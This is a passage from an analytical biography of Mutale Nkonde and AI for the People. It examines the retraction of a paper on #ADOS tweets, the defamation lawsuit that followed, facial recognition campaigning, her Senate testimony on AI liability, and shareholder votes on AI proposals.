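On timing, the authors replied that their findings were "really only about what garners attention" and not necessarily about intention. They thereby gave up the claim Abrahams was attacking, "the strategic weaponization of breaking news", which is in the paper's title.

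### Coded language and the authors' narrower claim

The authors conceded less about what the tweets meant. Abrahams doubted the wordplay in "borders matter" and wrote that they had no evidence that the tweet was one of many, and no argument for treating support for border control as racist. They "vigorously" defended their reading of the phrase, though they could not prove intent. They wrote that Carnell was a skilled speaker who knew her audience and had chosen the phrase deliberately. Abrahams also could not see why they had put identity ahead of Harris's record as a prosecutor when interpreting the tweet about her. They answered that this was an interpretive decision.

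They also argued that the reviewers lacked the cultural knowledge to judge the study. They noted that most of the research team could have called themselves ADOS. They described a history of ADOS campaigns built around popular culture, including one in 2019 against the film *Harriet*, in which a Black British actress played Harriet Tubman. They argued that a reviewer who did not know that history would miss why an essay about *Black Panther* mattered.

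The argument has some merit for the interpretations. Readers who share a background do notice things that others miss, and Desmarais had said that this part was not his field. But the argument does not support the statements about Boseman and COVID-19, which depended on counting.

The authors then said they had never decided who gets to speak for ADOS, a flaw they considered more far-reaching than any the reviewers had found. The name can refer to the founders' organisation, local chapters, people who use the hashtag or everyone whose ancestors were enslaved in the United States. The paper analysed what the founders wrote, then used the volume of tweets from all users of the hashtag to argue that the founders' writing was typical. As an example, the authors cited a California chapter that broke with the founders in January 2021 and took a new name. The chapter had received credit for the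 law that created the state's reparations task force, and the paper left out this side of the movement.

They proposed replacing the original finding with a smaller one, that the posts drawing the most engagement around #ADOS concerned emotional grievances about identity more than policy, advocacy or cultural celebration. Other kinds of post might still be in the majority, and some of the engagement might come from critics. They called the finding an "existence proof" that someone can turn legitimate grievances to harmful ends.

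This claim is more careful, but the paper does not establish it either. That would require sorting a large set of tweets into those categories and comparing the engagement each category received, and the paper reports no such comparison.

### The dispute over the journal's conduct

The authors thought the journal should never have put them in this position. They said the paper had attracted little attention until early July 2021, when ADOS supporters began a targeted attack on them, their institutions and their funders. They listed journalists who had received similar treatment, and called the review a "capitulation to harassment". Carnell gave a different account of those months in a statement to Retraction Watch, which EURweb reprinted. She said the authors had blocked her and Moore on social media and ignored their calls and emails.

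Both accounts may be accurate. The editors acknowledged that the complaint prompted the review, but the Boseman figures would be the same no matter who had asked for them. A journal can both defend its authors against abuse and correct their paper.

The authors also wrote that they could only assume racial and gender bias lay behind the process. They cited a July text exchange between Nkonde and Joan Donovan, the research director of Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which publishes the journal. In their account, Donovan had said theirs was not an expert team. Donovan sat on the journal's editorial board but wrote neither review. According to Semafor's *Inside Harvard's misinformation meltdown* (2023), she later said she had no part in publishing the paper and that the journal's senior academic sponsor and Harvard's lawyers led the retraction. Nkonde's allies continued to blame Donovan. Jessie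 Daniels, a professor at Hunter College, wrote to her in October 2022, accusing her of a "whisper campaign" against Nkonde and demanding an apology.

Their complaint about peer review was better founded. They pointed out that most of the weaknesses were visible in the manuscript, so the journal could have raised them before publication. They had written the paper quickly, with campaigners, for a journal that advertised its speed. They said a purely academic project would have treated it as a first draft.

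On 9 December 2021 the journal told Nkonde that it would retract the paper. She replied by letter on 15 December, speaking only for herself. She said that she and her co-authors had answered the journal's questions promptly in September and had heard nothing since. She asked the board to stand by its authors against what she called a racist misinformation campaign, to explain publicly how it vets controversial work, and to let the team correct the paper. She argued that the journal shared responsibility for any errors with the authors, and that a retraction could end the careers of Black women scholars.

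She also says in her letter that the paper went through six months of peer review. That is hard to reconcile with the dates, because the tweets run to 30 September 2020 and the paper appeared less than four months later.

### The retraction

The HKS Misinformation Review went ahead with the retraction on 20 December. In the retraction note, its editors cited flaws in the method, discrepancies between the data and the reported findings, and the authors' concessions. They added that the outcome "also represents a failure of the journal's editorial process" and promised to examine their procedures. The editors thus accepted part of Nkonde's argument about shared responsibility, but they did not grant her request for a correction.

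The note is harsher than Desmarais's review, one of the two behind it. The editors wrote that the external review found that the study "failed to meet professional standards of validity and reliability". Those words do not appear in the review Desmarais published, and his advice to cut the quantitative part reads more like a request for heavy revision than a call for withdrawal. But the revised paper would have depended entirely on its reading of a few tweets, and Abrahams had called that reading "neither rigorous nor balanced". The two reviews together make a strong case for retraction, though Desmarais's alone makes a weaker one.

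The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review Retracts Article, Admitting Editorial 'Failure'* (2022) opened by saying that the journal had "admitted to publishing misinformation". That went further than the editors had. They called the conclusions unreliable or invalid, which leaves open whether any particular claim about ADOS is false. Retraction Watch's *Harvard journal retracts paper on Black advocacy in elections* reported that the abstract was no longer online. The journal's website now carries the full text with "Retracted" before the title.

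Carnell said the paper had damaged a movement that was winning mainstream attention. Moore said the retraction did not repair the harm, and asked for apologies from Harvard, the Shorenstein Center and Nkonde.

### The lawsuit

In July 2022 Carnell and Moore sued Harvard University, the Kennedy School, the Shorenstein Center, MoveOn and the paper's authors for defamation, according to The Harvard Crimson. The founders said they had suffered emotional distress and loss of reputation and earning capacity. Harvard declined to comment, and MoveOn did not respond to the newspaper.

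They sued in a state court and also claimed negligent publication, according to The College Fix's *Harvard 'misinformation' journal sued for defamation, false statements*. Their complaint listed four damaging suggestions in the paper: that they spread disinformation to voters, ignored COVID-19, worked to stop Black Americans from voting for Democrats, and had ties to Russian disinformation. For the last of these, they quoted the paper's statement that it was "natural to suspect ADOS of being propped up by Russian activity".

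Neither reviewer had dealt with that sentence. The authors did not endorse the suspicion and reported that ADOS rejected it, but they published it without offering any evidence.

The complaint also overstated the delay. It accused the defendants of ignoring requests for a retraction for "over a year", but the paper was withdrawn eleven months after publication, and the first review was complete within about two months of the rebuttal. The founders had better grounds to complain that the journal had both reviews by late August but left the paper in place for another four months.

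The College Fix later reported in an editor's note that, according to court records, the lawsuit was settled in May 2023. The note does not give the settlement's terms, and a settlement does not decide whether the paper was defamatory.

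## Media education, narrative work and AI policy from 2021 to 2026

During the dispute over the Twitter study, AI for the People also campaigned against facial recognition, and the public record of that work is clearer. The campaign was meant to include a handbook, "Facial Recognition Tool Kit: A Guide for Black and Other Advocates of Color", which the Notre Dame institute describes as Nkonde's fellowship project there in 2020–21. The guide does not appear to have been published under that title, and its contents and readership are unknown.

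### Ban the Scan

In January 2021 Amnesty International launched Ban the Scan, a global campaign against facial recognition that started in New York City. Amnesty's *Ban dangerous facial recognition technology that amplifies racist policing* lists AI for the People among eight local partners, alongside the New York Civil Liberties Union and a state senator. They wanted a law to stop the city's police using the technology for mass surveillance. Nkonde said at the launch that the technology put innocent New Yorkers "on a perpetual line up". Her organisation also co-produced a film for the campaign, according to her Council on Foundations biography, which gives no title or audience figures.

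The campaign's website shows how narrative change is supposed to work. Amnesty International's *Ban The Scan New York City* opens with a question about the reader's face. It then reports 22,000 uses of facial recognition in the city since 2017 and asks New Yorkers to press the City Council for a ban. At launch, the site could also generate a comment for them to send on the police department's policy. It goes on to tell the story of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist. Police besieged his apartment for five hours in August 2020 after accusing him of assaulting an officer by shouting through a megaphone. A camera caught one officer holding a printout from the department's facial identification section. The site also tells the story of the tenants of Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn, whose landlord wanted to install facial recognition.

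Readers start with a question about their own lives and a quick way to act on it, and the stories then introduce people affected by the issue. The design is sensible, but the tenants' victory is weak evidence for it because they won in November 2019, more than a year before the campaign began. By the time they won, residents in more than half of the complex's 700-odd units had organised and 130 people had taken legal action. Press coverage helped, but nobody can say how much it would have achieved alone.

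The city acted more slowly than the landlord. Amnesty International UK's *New York City, USA* reports later research for the campaign, in which volunteers mapped more than 25,500 cameras. It still describes "shocking" surveillance through facial recognition. The camera count shows that people took part, but neither Amnesty nor AI for the People appears to have measured whether the film or the website changed anyone's mind.

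The website also argues that facial recognition threatens rights "when it works, and also when it doesn't work". A campaign about misidentification alone could result in more accurate software, which would let police track Black people more reliably. Nkonde raised the same concern in a 2022 interview with the podcast Black Euphoria, when she asked whether Black people should want to help these systems recognise them better.

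### Films, *Black Panther* and the year 2042

Nkonde's first attempt to reach a wider public on facial recognition was a television news segment about shareholders challenging companies over it. The segment won a regional New York Emmy in 2021. According to her House biography, she had also finished a film on Afrofuturism, the tradition of imagining Black futures through science fiction and technology. She submitted it to the Smithsonian's air and space museum in January 2022, but the biography does not include the museum's response. The Martha's Vineyard African American Film Festival accepted the film for its 2022 shorts programme.

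The Afrofuturism came from *Black Panther*, the film whose star's death was discussed in the retracted paper. Nkonde told Black Euphoria that she had seen it ten times. She and some early employees began asking what laws and ways of thinking a country like its fictional Wakanda would need. Her best example was the beads that characters wear, which hold their medical records. Nothing in the film suggests that anyone sells those records, so she used the beads to illustrate a "closed data system" and to start discussions about rules for wearable devices. The beads are already familiar to an audience that would never read a privacy bill. Nkonde doesn't explain in the interview how people would go from liking the idea to supporting a particular law.

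She also described a project on what Black people want from the year 2042. The organisation consulted 19 Black people who think about the future, and aimed for ten principles, a number borrowed from a song by the rapper Biggie. Three themes stood out:

- restoring the environment, with urban farms and a rethinking of city space
- designing technology to make the most vulnerable people safer
- ending homophobia and transphobia in Black communities, and letting people be disabled, fat or dark-skinned without having to conform

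Nkonde invited listeners to an event in New York around Juneteenth 2023. Nineteen invited participants can supply ideas, but their views don't show what Black Americans in general want.

There is much less evidence of teaching in the ordinary sense. In 2021, the Nathan Cummings Foundation described the group's method as "entertainment education", which means putting lessons into entertainment. According to her Oxford Internet Institute biography, Nkonde began forming partnerships with historically Black colleges and universities in 2022 to diversify AI ethics. The biography doesn't name any colleges or courses, or give the number of students. The MacArthur Foundation wrote in 2023 that the organisation "supports journalists", which might mean training them or answering their questions.

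### Whether lessons and warnings work

Since the organisation has published no measurements, the best available test of its approach is research on similar methods. *A digital media literacy intervention increases discernment between mainstream and false news in the United States and India* (Guess, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) reports the effects of showing people a short list of tips for spotting false news. In a nationally representative American sample, the tips improved people's ability to tell mainstream from false headlines by 26.5 percent, and some of the improvement remained weeks later. The tips also made people slightly more doubtful of mainstream headlines. They had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India.

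In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested short videos they had made to inoculate viewers against manipulative techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, the videos made viewers better at recognising the techniques. When the researchers ran videos as YouTube advertisements and asked viewers a question within a day, recognition improved by only about 5 percent.

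This gives fairly good support to the video Win Black made in 2020 with tips on spotting bad information. It supports the Philadelphia campaign less, because ADOS's advice on down-ballot voting contained no false headline to spot. The main results also cover the samples as a whole, so they do not show how well such lessons work for Black Americans, or whether a familiar film or a trusted local voice makes them work better. Nkonde's approach depends on both. A trial that gave Black participants the same message with and without the popular culture would do much to settle this.

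### From communications firm to "Responsible AI Team"

Early biographies describe AI for the People as a creative agency or a communications firm. In 2022 Nkonde called it a "public sector communications firm" and contrasted it with firms that promote smoking. Private foundations paid for much of the work, so she seems to have meant "public interest", the phrase the MacArthur Foundation used a year later. Critical Race Digital Studies now describes it as a "public sector Responsible AI Team that focuses on product policy". At technology companies, responsible AI teams look for harm in the company's products, and product policy means the rules for what a product may do. A Salzburg Global biography updated in February 2026 describes it as a nonprofit that advises "major decision makers".

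The MacArthur Foundation also left research out of its 2023 grant description, which gives the purpose of the money as raising public awareness. In the 2021 description, the organisation conducts research and uses it to design campaigns, and the money was partly "to create new knowledge". The retraction came between the two grants, but the foundation gives no reason for the change.

Nkonde told Black Euphoria in 2022 that the organisation was already working with technology companies, which she did not name, on products that might come out around 2040. Her best-known corporate role is with TikTok, where she has sat on an outside council since 2020. Her biographies call it a content moderation board, a content moderation advisory council or a content advisory council. The last two names are more informative, because "board" suggests a power to decide. She serves with six other experts, according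 to Salzburg Global. The biographies do not identify any TikTok rule that she helped to change.

Biographies are also the main evidence for her work with governments and the United Nations. They mention a UN round table on AI in 2020, advice to the UN Business and Technology Project from 2023 and a series of White House round tables in 2024, but give no agendas or results. According to a conference biography, the organisation wanted a planned UN declaration on the rights of people of African descent to treat freedom from algorithmic bias as a basic human right. Salzburg Global wrote on its page that the group "will be joining" UNESCO colleagues in Paris in June 2025. The wording was unchanged when the page was last updated eight months later, so it does not confirm that the visit took place.

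### The Senate statement

The 2023 Senate forum is better documented, because Nkonde's written statement survives. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, considered ordinary committee hearings insufficient for AI. The Senate AI Working Group held nine forums that autumn, including one on privacy and liability.

In *AI for the People Remarks on AI Liability*, Nkonde based her argument on product liability, the law on who pays when a product hurts someone. Under American law, a product can be defective in its design, manufacture or marketing, and she looked for a privacy problem to match each type of defect.

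Her strongest argument is about design. In 47 states, by her count, injured people have to prove a design defect themselves. Someone who cannot see inside an AI system may never learn that it misused their data, let alone prove it. She wanted companies to carry out impact assessments while testing their systems, as the Algorithmic Accountability Act would require, and she wanted Congress to pay for civil servants who could interpret the results. She also wanted federal standards that systems must meet before "being given permission to enter the US", a licensing system that would go far beyond the 2019 bill.

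The manufacturing argument concerned companies that collect more data than they need. Her example was Fog Data Science, which buys smartphone location data and sells police forces access to a searchable database of people's movements. She proposed data minimisation, a rule that companies may collect only the data they need. This remedy fits the problem, but the legal label doesn't, because a manufacturing defect is normally a departure from the intended design and companies that gather too much data usually do so intentionally.

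On marketing, she argued that ChatGPT's makers had used personal information and protected works without permission, and that customers might wrongly assume they had full rights to what they bought. She wanted a law requiring consent from the creators of source data. She cited the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, over a portrait of Prince based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, as a sign that courts would not tolerate datasets built without permission. But the Court ruled on the licensing of one image to a magazine publisher and did not consider AI training. It was also a copyright case, and copyright does not protect personal information in a dataset, such as someone's address or medical history.

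In the statement, Nkonde referred to protected classes, disparate impact and New York's stop-and-frisk policing, but did not use the words "Black" or "race". This may have been tactful in a bipartisan forum, but it is striking from the founder of an organisation that exists to bring race into these discussions.

### Shareholder votes

In 2025 AI for the People began using its shareholder votes to press large AI developers. According to Salzburg Global, "one of the earliest victories" was voting for Microsoft to research misinformation and disinformation in its generative AI models. The organisation also voted at Apple to protect diversity programmes.

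The Microsoft proposal did not pass. The 2023 version, reproduced in the investor network PRI's *AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation*, asked the board for an annual report on the risks to the company and to public welfare from Microsoft's part in spreading false information through AI. It won 21.20 percent of the vote. Open MIC, a nonprofit that organises shareholders, refiled it in July 2024 with the investment firm Arjuna Capital and the campaign group Ekō. That December it won 18.67 percent, with 957 million votes for and 4.17 billion against, according to Microsoft. A year later Microsoft's shareholders rejected all six outside proposals, according to GeekWire.

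"Victory" can therefore only mean that AI for the People voted the way it wanted to. A losing vote can still influence a company, and Microsoft did publish its first report on responsible AI in May 2024, after the first vote. But Open MIC thought the report inadequate, and Microsoft published it before AI for the People started voting. Open MIC also doesn't list AI for the People among those who refiled the proposal.

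Another proposal at the December 2024 meeting, for a report on where Microsoft gets its AI training data, was closer to what Nkonde had asked of the Senate. It won 36.19 percent of the vote, almost twice the support for the misinformation report. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* (2025) reports that support for AI-related proposals has generally been falling, along with support for other social and environmental proposals, although the number of AI-related proposals on the ballot held up in 2025.

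### Generative AI and the doctorate

Nkonde's more recent public argument about generative AI extends her older one about data. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Threat to the Real*, a VII Foundation interview for visual journalists, she spoke about racism in the data behind large language models and how it shapes the images that AI systems produce. This problem differs from disinformation because a biased picture can mislead without anyone intending it to.

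She is now studying for a doctorate in digital humanities at Cambridge, and her biographies describe the subject in three different ways. According to a speaker page for a UN forum, she studies how Black people can build resilience to misinformation and disinformation online. According to the sustainability news site Trellis, she studies how policies on the design of large language models affect Black lives. According to Salzburg Global, she studies far-right narratives that move from white to Black communities around the world, an interest that grew out of her work with TikTok.

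Doctoral projects often change, and one thesis could cover parts of all three. The last version is closest to the retracted paper, which also accused a Black movement of spreading right-wing ideas among Black audiences. That version would have the same problem, because similar views in two communities do not show that one took them from the other. None of these biographies lists a publication from the doctorate.
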